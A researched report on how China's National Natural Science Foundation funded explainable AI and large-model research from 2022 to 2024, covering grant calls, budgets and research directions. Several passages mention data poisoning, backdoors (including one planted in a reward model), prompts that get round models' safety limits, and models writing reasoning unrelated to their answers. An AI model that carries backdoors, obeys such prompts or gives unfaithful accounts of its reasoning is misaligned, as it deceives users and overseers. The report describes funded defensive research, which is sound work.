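# How the National Natural Science Foundation of China Funded Large Language Model Research after ChatGPT

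## NSFC and its explainable AI programme before ChatGPT

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the Chinese state's main funder of basic research. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved its creation on 14 February 1986, after 89 members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote to the leadership proposing a foundation that would learn from successful ones abroad, according to Macau University of Science and Technology's *NSFC Project Introduction*. Most of its money comes from the central budget, under rules the government restated in 2024 (Xinhua, 2024, *China revises regulations concerning use of natural science fund*). In 2025 it supported 58,800 projects with RMB 37.07 billion, about $5.4 billion (Li, 2026, *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*).

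When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, NSFC already had a programme for new AI methods, the Major Research Plan on Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods (the explainable AI programme). NSFC had designed it to fix the faults of existing AI systems, above all that people cannot see why these systems give the answers they do. Four years later the same programme was offering money to build models with tens of billions of parameters, a change visible in the calls NSFC published each year.

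NSFC's awards could differ from what it offered in those calls. In its *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023), for example, NSFC planned 25 to 30 small grants under the programme. It made 34, according to *Proposal Applications, Peer Review and Funding of the Department of Interdisciplinary Sciences in 2023* (2024), a review by NSFC staff Shen, Zhou and colleagues.

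### How NSFC steers research

NSFC issues its calls for proposals as project guides (项目指南), which list the research directions it will fund, the number and size of the grants, and the conditions for applicants. Researchers write their own title, aims, methods and budget, but must show which listed direction their proposal serves. They apply through a host institution, a university or research institute that is registered with NSFC and vouches for the application. NSFC therefore influences research by making some topics much easier to fund than others, though it cannot require anyone to work on them.

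How closely applicants must follow NSFC's list of topics depends on the type of grant. Most researchers apply to NSFC through its yearly round, which in 2022 closed on 20 March and included general, key, regional and young-scientist grants, among others, according to NSFC's notice *关于2022年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2022). Applicants for general and young-scientist grants choose their own topic within a discipline. NSFC's information sciences department, whose field includes AI, received 28,966 applications of all kinds in 2022 and sent each ordinary proposal to five reviewers, according to Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *2022年度信息科学部基金评审工作综述*.

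A special call (专项项目) is a one-off call on a single theme, outside that round. In October 2022, for example, NSFC's Department of Interdisciplinary Sciences (交叉科学部) gave researchers one week to apply for one or two grants, averaging RMB 500,000 over one year, to study how the natural sciences develop. The grant did not count toward NSFC's cap of two projects for senior researchers, so they risked little by applying. Special calls let NSFC respond to new developments within months without committing to a second round.

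A Major Research Plan (重大研究计划) runs for several years. NSFC sets the goals and a few core scientific problems at the start, then publishes a guide each year with new directions under them. It wants the grants to form a "project cluster", so grant holders promise to follow common rules on sharing data, and they present their work to one another at a yearly meeting. There are three types of grant: cultivation projects, which are small and exploratory; key support projects, for teams that already have results; and integration projects, which combine several lines of work. NSFC's interdisciplinary department runs the explainable AI programme. In 2023, according to Shen and colleagues, the department funded 156 of 1,083 applications to its Major Research Plans (14.4 per cent), compared with 41 of 953 applications for special projects.

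The state funds larger AI projects with prescribed results through a separate channel, the National Science and Technology Major Program on new-generation AI. In its first open call of 2026, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, the programme's office required at least four yuan of matching money for every yuan from the state and set specific targets, including 30,000 users and five scientific breakthroughs for AI research agents; applicants must cover every target, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026). The division between basic research at NSFC and directed research elsewhere is not strict, however, because NSFC is also responsible for a sister Major Program on brain science and brain-inspired research (NSFC, 2026).

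### Large models, explainability and alignment

The explainable AI programme focuses on deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI. A deep-learning system is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure sets these automatically by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring its error, and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce that error.

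A large model (大模型 in the guides) is a neural network with many parameters, often billions, that its developers train on broad data rather than for one task. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn by predicting what comes next in text. Most of them use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that processes each word in a passage using information from the others. Developers call the training on broad data pre-training, and they then adjust, or fine-tune, the model for particular uses.

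Explainability (可解释, also translated as "interpretability") is the degree to which people can understand why an AI system gives a particular output. If an older loan-assessment program refuses an application, a clerk can look up the rule it applied, but in a neural network the reasons for the refusal are spread across millions of parameters, none of which means much on its own.

Alignment means making a model's behaviour fit intended values and safety requirements, as when developers train a chatbot to refuse to help build a weapon. It differs from explainability, because engineers may be unable to trace why a model behaves well or may understand exactly why it behaves badly. Explainability would still help with alignment, because people could examine why a model behaves as it does instead of relying only on its behaviour to judge it.

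### The programme in the 2022 guide

NSFC was accepting applications to the programme by June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The guide for that round, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, sets an application window of 16 to 23 June and a project start date of 1 January 2023, but does not give the programme's founding date.

NSFC said that deep learning had achieved important breakthroughs, but that its models were hard to explain, were easy to fool with doctored inputs, needed large amounts of data and computing power, and had weak theoretical foundations. This view was common among Chinese research planners. A 2020 draft guide for the science ministry's own AI project, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, had already criticised neural networks for their reliance on labelled examples, poor robustness, insufficient explainability and low energy efficiency.

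As a remedy, NSFC proposed combining rules with learning. Rules are knowledge that people can write down, such as a logical relation between concepts or an equation of physics, while learning is what the network extracts from data. If rules handle part of the reasoning, people can inspect that part and the network has less to learn from examples, which would address two of the complaints. However, people have to supply the rules. Physics has many, but everyday language has few that hold without exception, and language was where learning from large amounts of data was about to succeed most visibly.

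NSFC also wanted the new methods to be "generalizable" (可通用), meaning that the same methods should work across different fields and kinds of data, including speech, images and video. The translators of the 2023 guide point out that the Chinese word is close to the one in "artificial general intelligence", but in 2022 NSFC used it in this more modest sense.

Three core scientific problems follow from the diagnosis.

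The programme's first topic was the basic principles of deep learning. NSFC asked how models depend on their hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much each training step changes the parameters. It also asked for three bodies of theory, each about a different way a trained network can go wrong. Approximation theory concerns whether a network of a given shape could represent the right answer at all. The theory of generalization error concerns the gap between a network's performance on its training examples and its performance on new ones. Convergence theory concerns whether the training procedure arrives at a good set of parameters, and how fast.

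NSFC also wanted explainable and generalizable methods that combined rules with learning, were highly accurate, and worked without large amounts of annotated (hand-labelled) data. It asked for the databases and training platforms that such methods would need. Large language models could meet the condition about annotation, because in pre-training they learn to predict the next word of a text, which requires no labels. But pre-training requires enormous quantities of text, so these models could meet the condition while increasing the demand for data and computing power.

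The last core problem is using the new methods in science. Here NSFC asked for new physical models and algorithms, open-source scientific databases, and demonstrations on complex scientific problems.

These goals and core problems stay almost word for word the same through the 2026 guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), so the programme's changes appear only in the yearly directions.

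### What researchers could apply for in 2022

The 2022 guide has twelve directions, six for cultivation projects and six for key support projects. None of them contains the terms "large model" or "alignment", though they do include the ingredients of large models among their objects of study.

Two of the cultivation directions were purely theoretical. The first covered what different kinds of network can represent and how well they generalize, and NSFC listed transformers alongside convolutional, graph and recurrent networks. The second covered training. Its topics included the "loss landscape", which is how a network's error varies across all possible parameter settings, and over-parameterization, which is when a network has more parameters than its data seem to justify. Large models would soon make both topics more pressing, but in 2022 NSFC did not specify a model size for either.

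One research direction sought to combine data-driven machine learning with knowledge-driven symbolic computing to break through "the bottleneck of neural network models being unexplainable" (the wording is from the 2023 translation, which repeats the phrase). NSFC listed "knowledge-infused pre-trained models" among its topics. So NSFC already saw a place for pre-training, as one component of a hybrid system whose written knowledge would make the system easier to understand.

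Five of the twelve directions covered scientific and engineering computation: differential equations, the simulation of molecules and materials (one direction in each of the two grant sizes), the geometric design of industrial parts, and combustion in aircraft and space engines. That is a large share for a programme with "explainable" in its title, but it fits the remedy because the rules in these fields already exist as equations.

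Natural language appeared once, in a key support direction on a general framework for complex data, alongside video, speech, geographic data and point clouds (sets of measured points in space). NSFC wanted this framework to be explainable, to handle at least three kinds of data, and to reach the same accuracy with less than one ten-thousandth of the usual number of examples. Developers of language models then took the opposite approach, improving their models by giving them more data. The remaining key support directions covered privacy and the management of unstructured data.

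Safety had a cultivation direction of its own, "safe and reliable next-generation AI", with three strands. One was privacy. Researchers would use cryptography and federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without handing over their raw data. Another was defence against deliberate attack, and here NSFC named three kinds:

- Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters, often imperceptibly, so that a finished model makes a mistake.
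- Data poisoning is the planting of corrupt examples in the training data, which damages the model as it learns.
- A backdoor is a hidden trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input, and then does what the attacker wants.

The third strand was reliability in the absence of attacks, for instance when examples contain errors or when a model is given data unlike any it was trained on. NSFC suggested reasoning about cause and effect as one way to reach sounder decisions. It was more specific in the key support direction on privacy, where it called for provably secure methods, data releases that satisfy the anonymization requirements of China's Personal Information Protection Law, and an accuracy loss of no more than one per cent.

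These dangers all come from outside the model, from an attacker, a leak or bad data. NSFC did not ask for research on how to give a model acceptable values, or on what to do about a system that works as its builders intended and still produces harmful text. Those questions matter most for systems that converse with the public, and the 2022 directions include none. The work on attacks and backdoors would still apply to large models, since they are also neural networks.

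The sums were small. NSFC planned to fund 20 to 25 cultivation projects at about RMB 800,000 each over three years, and 6 to 8 key support projects at about RMB 3 million each over four years. These amounts cover direct research costs and exclude overheads. The planned total was RMB 34 million to 44 million, or roughly $5 million to $6 million. A cultivation project had about RMB 270,000 a year, enough for theory and modest experiments but far too little to train a large language model from scratch.

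In the same year, the science ministry planned to spend RMB 472 million on 16 tasks under its "Innovation 2030" project on new-generation AI, according to its guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022). That is more than ten times what NSFC offered through the explainable AI programme. One item, RMB 40 million for young scientists working on basic AI theory, was about as large as NSFC's whole call.

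## The first calls on large models, 2023 to January 2024

NSFC left its explainable AI programme largely unchanged in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Its first calls devoted to large models were small special calls. In November 2023, its management sciences department invited business scholars to study how large models change companies. In January 2024, its information sciences department offered six one-year grants for research on the models themselves, including how to align them with human values.

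### The explainable AI programme in 2023

NSFC dated the programme's new guide 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, had already publicly given his views on the chatbot on 5 March, during the annual session of the national legislature, according to Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023). But NSFC devoted none of the guide's eighteen directions to large models.

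Large language models fell under directions on other topics. In two cultivation directions on theory, NSFC asked how well different networks generalize and how to train them faster. Its examples included transformers, diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise step by step) and mixture-of-experts models (which save computation by running only some of their parts on each input). It also wanted a theory of pre-training followed by fine-tuning, the method behind ChatGPT. A theorist could therefore have applied to study either large language models or small networks.

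NSFC mentioned language models by name only as a tool for science. In a key support direction on scientific databases, it asked for pre-trained language models "that integrate disciplinary knowledge", alongside methods for extracting knowledge from research papers. The direction closest to ChatGPT covered human-computer interaction in specialized fields. NSFC wanted models that generate images, video and text in several languages, explainable methods for making decisions over several rounds of interaction, and ways to combine machine learning with knowledge search.

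Eight of the eighteen directions were about scientific computation or scientific data, and for these NSFC sometimes set very specific requirements. Applicants who wanted to build a platform for designing large biological molecules had to produce at least three new medical proteins in the laboratory and at least halve the time that traditional experiments take.

On safety, the 2023 guide was narrower than the 2022 one. NSFC replaced the cultivation direction on "safe and reliable" AI with one on privacy-preserving machine learning, which was to combine three cryptographic techniques:

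- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.
- Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that stay encrypted throughout.
- A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true, for instance that it ran a calculation correctly, without revealing anything else.

Researchers would also study adversarial examples, backdoors, and how to repair a model after such an attack. This direction no longer covered reliability in the absence of attacks, although theorists could still study robustness elsewhere in the programme. NSFC added nothing on harmful output or a model's values.

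NSFC kept the grant sizes and the number of key support projects as they were in 2022, but planned 25 to 30 cultivation projects instead of 20 to 25. That raised the total budget by about RMB 4 million, to between RMB 38 million and 48 million. Applications closed on 15 May 2023 and projects began on 1 January 2024, so even a researcher who fitted a large-model project into one of these directions could not start until thirteen months after ChatGPT's release.

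NSFC did not explain why it changed so little. One likely reason is that it had fixed the programme's core problems in advance, and four months left little time to rethink the directions under them.

### ChatGPT in NSFC's journal

It is hard to establish what NSFC's leaders thought of large models in 2023, because no statements by them from that year have been found, nor any record of an NSFC forum on the subject. But NSFC's journal, 中国科学基金, ran a special topic on ChatGPT in its fifth issue of 2023. Outside researchers wrote the two articles described here, so the articles show what the journal's editors considered worth discussing, not NSFC policy.

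In *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向*, Liu, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) from the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus described large models as an important path to general AI. They pointed to the scaling law that OpenAI proposed in 2020, a regular relation between a model's performance and its size, data and training computation. According to them, performance rises linearly as these inputs grow exponentially, so each further gain requires far more of them than the last. They wanted China to develop stronger models that it controls itself, and proposed research on new architectures, the mechanisms inside large models, smaller models for weak hardware, and safety.

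Researchers still listed explainability as a problem, but as one among several. In *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2023) named six areas for future work, including explainability and the safe, controllable generation of content. They gave the example of a medical model that diagnoses a disease correctly but cannot show the basis for the diagnosis, which would make doctors and patients less willing to trust it.

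In the journal's first issue of 2024, *ChatGPT技术在生物医药领域的应用潜力与风险* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2024) argued that ChatGPT would extend biomedical researchers' expertise without replacing it.

Much of what Liu and colleagues proposed reappeared in NSFC's call a few months later. Their article may not have influenced the call, since many AI researchers were working on the same problems at the time.

### Basic research on generative AI

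NSFC's information sciences department accepted applications to its special call "Basic Research on Generative AI" from 18 to 22 January 2024, for projects starting on 1 March. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content. In the call's guide, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, NSFC wrote that large language models can store knowledge, understand and write text and code, and reason through complex tasks. It added that people regard them as one possible technical route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities instead of skill at a single task.

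NSFC was cautious, attributing the view to others and leaving room for other routes. But it went further than in the explainable AI programme, which had the more modest aim of "generalizable" methods.

The faults NSFC listed had also changed since 2022. It now wrote that the theory behind emergence (abilities that appear in larger models but not in smaller ones) was unclear, that computation was expensive, that generated content was not safe enough, and that models were hard to evaluate automatically. The word "explainable" does not occur in the guide. NSFC justified the spending by citing China's strategic position and international competitiveness, as it had in the older programme.

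One of the call's six directions was to find the mechanism behind emergence and three related abilities: in-context learning, instruction fine-tuning and chain of thought. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Instruction fine-tuning trains a model further on pairs of instructions and good answers, after which it can follow instructions more generally. Chain of thought means working through intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. The prompt shows the model the steps of a solution (13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24), which helps it reason better.

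NSFC wanted tools that could reveal the mathematics behind these abilities. This is the part of the call closest to explainability, but NSFC planned to use the findings to improve models' reasoning and their ability to break down complex tasks. The explainable AI programme was meant to help people understand a system's answers. The same tools might serve both purposes.

The direction on new architectures dealt with the amount of computation transformers need for long texts. A transformer's central operation, self-attention, compares every word with every other word, so a text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. NSFC asked for versions of self-attention that need less computation, for a single architecture that could handle text, images and other data, and for designs that don't use the transformer.

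NSFC also wanted more efficient ways to train and run large models, especially for teams with little computing power and for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The training methods had to suit Chinese hardware and software and keep communication between machines low. Research on running models could be feasible even for a small team. Liu and colleagues describe one common method, storing each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 16 halves the memory a model needs, with similar accuracy. The cost of computing remained a concern, and in a November 2024 special call on data science and AI, the same department warned against blind competition over computing power.

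For automatic evaluation, researchers would build standards and test sets covering factual accuracy, usefulness, logic, harmlessness, instruction following and long-document handling. Liu and colleagues explain that multiple-choice tests are easy to score but cover only part of what a model does, and that the questions may have leaked into its training data. Human evaluation is closer to real use, but judges are subjective and disagree with one another.

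The last direction covered models for finance, education, medicine and science. NSFC proposed further pre-training and fine-tuning on material from each field. As in the explainable AI programme, NSFC wanted researchers to add expert knowledge to the models, but here the aim was to improve performance in the field.

### What NSFC asked for on alignment

NSFC gave alignment its own research direction, "value and safety alignment strategies for large models". Two alignment methods were standard when NSFC wrote the call, and both articles in its journal describe them. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which answers people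 will prefer, then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher.

NSFC asked for better techniques than these. The new techniques should match "human value preferences", be "sustainable", generalize well and withstand attack. NSFC did not explain "sustainable", but it may mean that the alignment should last as a model changes. Generalizing well means that a model behaves acceptably in situations its training did not cover. On attacks, Liu and colleagues report that attackers had used specially written prompts to get around models' safety limits. They also report that researchers had planted a backdoor in a reward model, which made the older work on backdoors relevant to alignment too.

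NSFC also wanted "alignment and surpassing" in safety ethics and in cognitive reasoning. The phrase is obscure, but it probably means that models should match people in both respects and then do better. If so, NSFC was treating alignment partly as a way to make models more capable. The rest of the direction is more conventional: models should be both harmless and effective, and alignment algorithms should be stable in training and reliable in use.

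NSFC did not specify whose values models should be aligned with. The journal articles suggest how Chinese researchers might have understood "value alignment". Liu and colleagues proposed a system for reviewing the ideological content of what models generate. Zhang and colleagues cited a Tsinghua University classification that sorts unsafe conversations into eight categories, including political sensitivity, crime, mental health, discrimination and privacy. A project on value alignment could thus cover censoring political content as well as refusing to help with a crime. NSFC did not mention models that deceive their developers or escape human control.

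Even so, this was a change from the safety directions of 2022 and 2023, because NSFC was now also offering to fund research on how a model should behave when nobody is attacking it.

### Six small grants

NSFC planned six one-year grants of RMB 500,000 each, or RMB 3 million in all. That is about what it offered for a single key support project in the explainable AI programme. There were also six directions, so NSFC may have intended one grant for each, but the guide does not require this. If NSFC did divide the money that way, alignment received RMB 500,000, about $70,000.

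One of these grants was close in size to the average grant in NSFC's General Program, which was RMB 494,600 in 2023, according to Hao, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *2023年度国家自然科学基金项目申请、评审与资助工作综述*. That was enough for a small team to analyse or fine-tune existing models, but not to train a large one.

The conditions favoured established researchers who could act quickly. Applicants needed a senior academic title and experience of basic research, and postdoctoral researchers could not apply. The grants did not count toward NSFC's project cap. Universities in Hong Kong could take part through branches on the mainland. Hong Kong Baptist University, for example, invited its staff to apply through its research institute in Shenzhen. Proposals had to carry an NSFC subject code from F02 or from F06, the set for artificial intelligence.

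NSFC does not appear to have published a list of the winners, so it is unclear whether it made all six awards or whether any went to alignment.

### Large models in business research

NSFC's management sciences department accepted applications from 15 to 20 November 2023 for a special call on general large models and business administration, two months before the call on generative AI. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (2023) set out the terms for its staff in *关于申报2023年度国家自然科学基金“基于通用大模型的工商管理前沿科学问题研究”专项项目的通知*.

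The department argued that large models let people operate machines in ordinary language and make it possible to industrialize mental work that only humans could do before. It said this would change how companies organize people, money and data, and it wanted to help Chinese companies lead in developing and using the models.

It offered four directions:

- company strategy and organization theory when large models help make decisions
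- the psychology and management of employees who work with machines
- organizational learning and innovation
- financial management and auditing with several kinds of data

None of these was about making the models safe. The department planned about four grants averaging RMB 2 million, or about RMB 8 million in total. A project would receive about RMB 500,000 a year, the same as in the generative AI call, but for four years instead of one. NSFC thus planned to spend more than twice as much on this study of large models in business as on its first call about how the models work.

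A year later the department issued a second call, on business administration in the era of generative AI. It planned about five grants, again averaging RMB 2 million each over four years, and took applications from 30 October to 3 November 2024, according to NSFC's *2024年度国家自然科学基金委员会管理科学部专项项目指南* (2024). The call covered digital agents that deal with people on a company's behalf, the value of skilled employees, accounting information, new product development, and personalized marketing.

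This time the department included some of the risks. Its five research topics under digital agents included governance and risk prevention, as well as adjusting the agents' design to align them with human values. In the accounting direction, it warned that generative AI could increase false and biased information, and asked how regulators and auditors might detect the risks. Alignment had spread from computer science to management research within a year, though only as one topic within a larger direction.

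At least one award from the second call is public. In December 2024 Zeng Fu'e, a professor at Wuhan University, won RMB 2 million for a project on new product development with generative AI, according to Wuhan University's *【NSFC Key Project】 ZENG Fu'e* (2025). The project's title closely matches one of the five directions, and the amount equals the planned average.

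## Large models enter the main AI programme in 2024

In April 2024, three months after its first small call on generative AI, NSFC made large models a separate topic in the explainable AI programme. In November, its information sciences department offered another RMB 35 million for research on data, generative AI and safety. That call opened with a blunt list of weaknesses in Chinese AI research, and NSFC used it to steer researchers away from competing over computing power.

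### The programme's 2024 guide

NSFC accepted applications to the programme from 15 to 22 April 2024, for projects starting on 1 January 2025. It kept the programme's goals, including the plan to combine rules with learning. But five of the guide's nineteen directions now mentioned large models, and two of them were for the larger key support grants. Four directions were mainly about scientific computation or scientific data, half as many as in 2023, although one covered a broad range of topics, from batteries to combustion.

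The 2024 programme still included explainability. A key support direction asked for methods that combine logical reasoning, knowledge and rules in an explainable framework, the remedy NSFC had proposed in 2022. NSFC also mentioned explainability in its directions on brain-inspired models, graph networks and quantum machine learning, but not in any of the five directions on large models. A researcher could therefore get funding for work on large models without making them easier to explain.

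### The fundamental problems of large models

The new cultivation direction, "fundamental problems of large models", is mostly a list of things that theorists could not yet account for.

NSFC began with representation and generalization, both already topics in the 2022 guide. A transformer's depth limits what it can represent, because a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of successive calculations before each word, and some problems need more. Large networks often generalize even when they have far more parameters than training examples, although older statistical theory predicts that such models will memorize the examples and fail on anything else.

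Training stability is a more practical problem. A model's error usually falls slowly during training, but sometimes it jumps without warning, and developers may have to return to a saved copy and repeat the work. NSFC listed these "loss spikes" in a separate direction on training algorithms, alongside a related puzzle called the "edge of stability". Training moves the parameters downhill on the error surface, in steps whose size depends on a setting called the learning rate, η. On a simple bowl-shaped surface with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last. In real networks, the curvature often rises to about this limit and stays there while the error keeps falling, which the simple theory does not predict.

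Scaling laws are usually power laws, in which a model's error is proportional to N^−α, where N is its number of parameters. In the law OpenAI proposed in 2020, α was about 0.076 for model size. A model ten times as large would have an error about 16 per cent lower if it were not limited by data or computing power. Developers fit such curves to small models to decide whether a large one is worth training. With a theory of why the curves have this shape, they could also predict where the curves stop holding.

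Emergence is hard to reconcile with scaling laws, because a model's error falls smoothly with size while some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The way researchers score tasks may partly explain this. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as models grow, the chance of getting all ten right (p¹⁰) rises from 0.1 per cent to 35 per cent, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. NSFC left open whether emergence is a real change in the models or a result of the scoring.

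NSFC also asked about structured state models, an alternative to the transformer. These models read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. In the simplest version, the summary after word t is hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, where xₜ is the new word in numerical form and A and B are parameters. The computation required grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas for a transformer's self-attention it grows with the square of the length. But an old word's influence shrinks every time the model applies A. If A were 0.9, a word's influence after 100 more words would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, less than 0.003 per cent of its original value. NSFC wanted to know whether these models have the "curse of memory", in which a network needs exponentially more parameters or training to capture links between distant inputs.

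The remaining topics concern what a model does after training. In its January call on generative AI, NSFC had already asked about in-context learning and chain of thought, wanting to use the findings to improve models' reasoning, and in April it asked why they work. In-context learning is puzzling because the model's parameters do not change, so any learning has to happen while the model processes the prompt. One hypothesis is that transformers learn during pre-training to do something like fitting a simple statistical model to the examples in the prompt.

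Chain of thought may help because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before writing each word. When a model writes out an intermediate step, that step is fed back as input, so the model gets another full round of calculation for every word it writes. Even if this is why the written steps help, they aren't necessarily a reliable account of the model's reasons, since a model can also write a plausible argument that had little to do with its answer.

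Length generalization is the ability to handle inputs longer than any in the training data. For example, a model trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits may or may not be able to add 40-digit numbers. It should succeed if it has learned to carry digits, but will probably fail if it has learned patterns specific to short numbers. Testing it on longer numbers is therefore an easy way to find out which it has learned.

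Most of this work suited a small grant, because theorists need little computing power and can test many of their ideas on small networks.

### Building multimodal models and choosing their data

NSFC asked for much more engineering in its key support direction on multimodal foundation models, which handle several kinds of data at once. Applicants had to build a model with at least 7 billion parameters that could represent, align and generate at least three kinds of data. "Align" here means matching the kinds of data to one another, such as a sentence to the part of an image it describes, and doesn't refer to values. NSFC suggested testing the models in car cockpits, self-driving vehicles or conversation.

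Seven billion parameters was the only minimum model size in the 2024 guide. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 14 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single good graphics processor, though training it takes several times as much. NSFC did not require teams to train the model from scratch, so they could extend an existing open model. They had to collect at least 100 times as much unlabelled or imperfectly labelled data as labelled data, and use it to keep improving the model.

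Another key support direction was choosing data during training. Developers normally clean, filter and mix their data first, and then train the model on the result. NSFC wanted an alternative in which the training system picks each new batch of data according to the current state of the model. It could save computing power by skipping text that the model already predicts well, for example. However, scoring the candidate examples also takes computing power, and the examples with the highest error may be garbled or mislabelled, and so useless for training.

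A smaller cultivation direction covered the same problem from the data side. Researchers would work out how to measure data quality, how to select data efficiently, what proportions of different sources to mix, and whether large models could label data themselves. In a direction on video, NSFC asked for a training method that would do for video models what next-word prediction does for language models.

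### Safety in the 2024 guide

The cultivation direction on AI safety was broader than in 2023. NSFC kept privacy, adversarial examples and backdoors, and listed data poisoning alongside them. It also asked how machine-learning frameworks, the software used to build and run models, could interfere with a model, damage it or take control of it. This threat differs from a doctored input because the framework can be compromised even when the model itself is sound.

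At the end of the direction, NSFC asked for ways to assess and rate the fairness and reliability of data and models, "including large models". Fairness usually means that a model does not treat people worse because of the group they belong to. NSFC had dropped reliability from the safety direction in 2023 and brought it back here as something to measure. Ratings could help buyers or regulators compare models.

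NSFC did not ask for value alignment in this guide, although its information sciences department had made alignment a separate research direction three months earlier. This may be because NSFC divides work between departments, and the interdisciplinary department runs the explainable AI programme. Applicants could still have proposed alignment research under the guide's open direction, which covered new algorithms and models related to the programme's theme.

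### A smaller budget for more topics

NSFC planned to fund about 25 cultivation projects at up to RMB 800,000 each over three years, and about six key support projects at about RMB 3 million each over four years. The total was RMB 38 million at most, equal to the bottom of the range for 2023. The programme therefore added large models without any extra money, and proposals on them had to compete with those on other topics.

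NSFC did not reserve funding for multimodal models or for choosing data during training. It listed eight key support directions but planned only about six grants, so it might have made no award for either topic.

### The November 2024 special call

The information sciences department's special call, "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence", had a bigger yearly budget than the programme. NSFC published the notice on 15 November 2024 and took applications from 1 to 10 December. Researchers had to decide quickly because universities needed time for their own checks. NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence"* (2024) asked interested staff to come forward by 26 November.

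NSFC planned to spend RMB 35 million on 10 to 15 two-year grants averaging RMB 2 million to 3 million. This total was nearly twelve times the RMB 3 million it had offered in January. It was slightly less than the explainable AI programme's total for 2024, but the programme's money was spread over three or four years. The special call therefore provided more per year, at RMB 17.5 million compared with about RMB 11 million for the programme's new grants.

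NSFC justified the call by saying that China's basic AI research "lacks major original results" overall and had not yet produced an internationally competitive set of methods. It also listed scarce high-quality data, the high cost of training and running models, incomplete evaluation, too little work on disruptive technology, low returns, and incomplete rules for governance and safety. A funder has reason to stress weaknesses when it asks for proposals to fix them, and NSFC gave no evidence for the list. But the judgement is harsher than in the 2022 guide, where NSFC criticised deep learning in general, not Chinese researchers' contribution to it.

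NSFC proposed starting from "logic, rules and rationality" and looking for a low-carbon approach that avoids blindly competing over computing power and resources. This runs against the usual lesson of scaling laws, that developers can get better models by spending more on computing. NSFC may have had practical reasons, since a grant of RMB 3 million could not pay for the computing needed to compete, and the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. NSFC did not mention the export controls, but it encouraged applicants to test their work on Chinese hardware and software. Applicants had to describe these tests in their proposals, along with any plans to release their algorithms and models as open source.

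The words "logic" and "rules" recall the explainable AI programme, in which NSFC had wanted systems to do part of their reasoning with written rules. But in the November directions, it mostly wanted researchers to use knowledge to produce better training data or more realistic output.

### Data and generative AI

Four of the call's twelve directions were about data. NSFC asked for:

- an analysis of the structure of complex data, to reduce overfitting (when a model memorizes its examples) and make it easier to determine the limits of what a model can predict
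- synthetic data for fields where real data are scarce, including examples of complex logical reasoning, with tests on mathematics and physics problems
- datasets that incorporate expert knowledge, to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact)
- ways to combine coarse and detailed data, and to learn from examples with wrong labels

NSFC suggested a "weak-to-strong" mechanism for synthetic data. The term usually means that a weaker model helps to train a stronger one. The risk is that the stronger model copies the weaker one's mistakes, which may be why NSFC chose mathematics and physics for the tests, where a program can often check the answers.

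Five directions were about generative AI. One was to shrink large models so that they could run on phones and other small devices with less energy. Another was to build models that take in and produce several kinds of data together, including long videos that stay consistent. NSFC also wanted world models, which predict how an environment will change, often in response to an action. Existing video generators can produce physically impossible scenes, so researchers would build in knowledge of physics and test the results on humanoid robots or self-driving cars. For industry, NSFC asked for models with new, low-power architectures that can measure the limits of their own knowledge, with trials in medicine, education or electricity grids.

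The fifth direction was about emotion. NSFC wanted models with more personality that could recognize how users feel, improve their mood and change their behaviour patterns, with tests in psychological counselling. The same abilities could be used to manipulate customers. NSFC asked for a benchmark of how well such models work, but did not mention safeguards against misuse.

### Governance and security

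NSFC devoted the remaining three directions to governance and security. If it spread the money evenly over all twelve, these three would receive almost RMB 9 million.

One was on testing AI agents, systems in which a large model perceives its surroundings, makes plans and acts on them. NSFC wanted researchers to assess security and privacy risks at each of these stages and when several agents work together. Testing a chatbot's answers would miss many of these risks, because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look safe.

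Another direction was called "intrinsic safety and controllability", meaning safety that comes from the model itself rather than from a filter around it. Researchers would study why models are fragile and develop ways to visualize what individual neurons respond to. This was the closest the call came to research on explaining large models. But NSFC grouped this work with watermarks that would let a developer prove it owns a model, and with detecting abnormal behaviour when people use a model. "Controllable" therefore covered a developer's control over its property as well as over what the model does.

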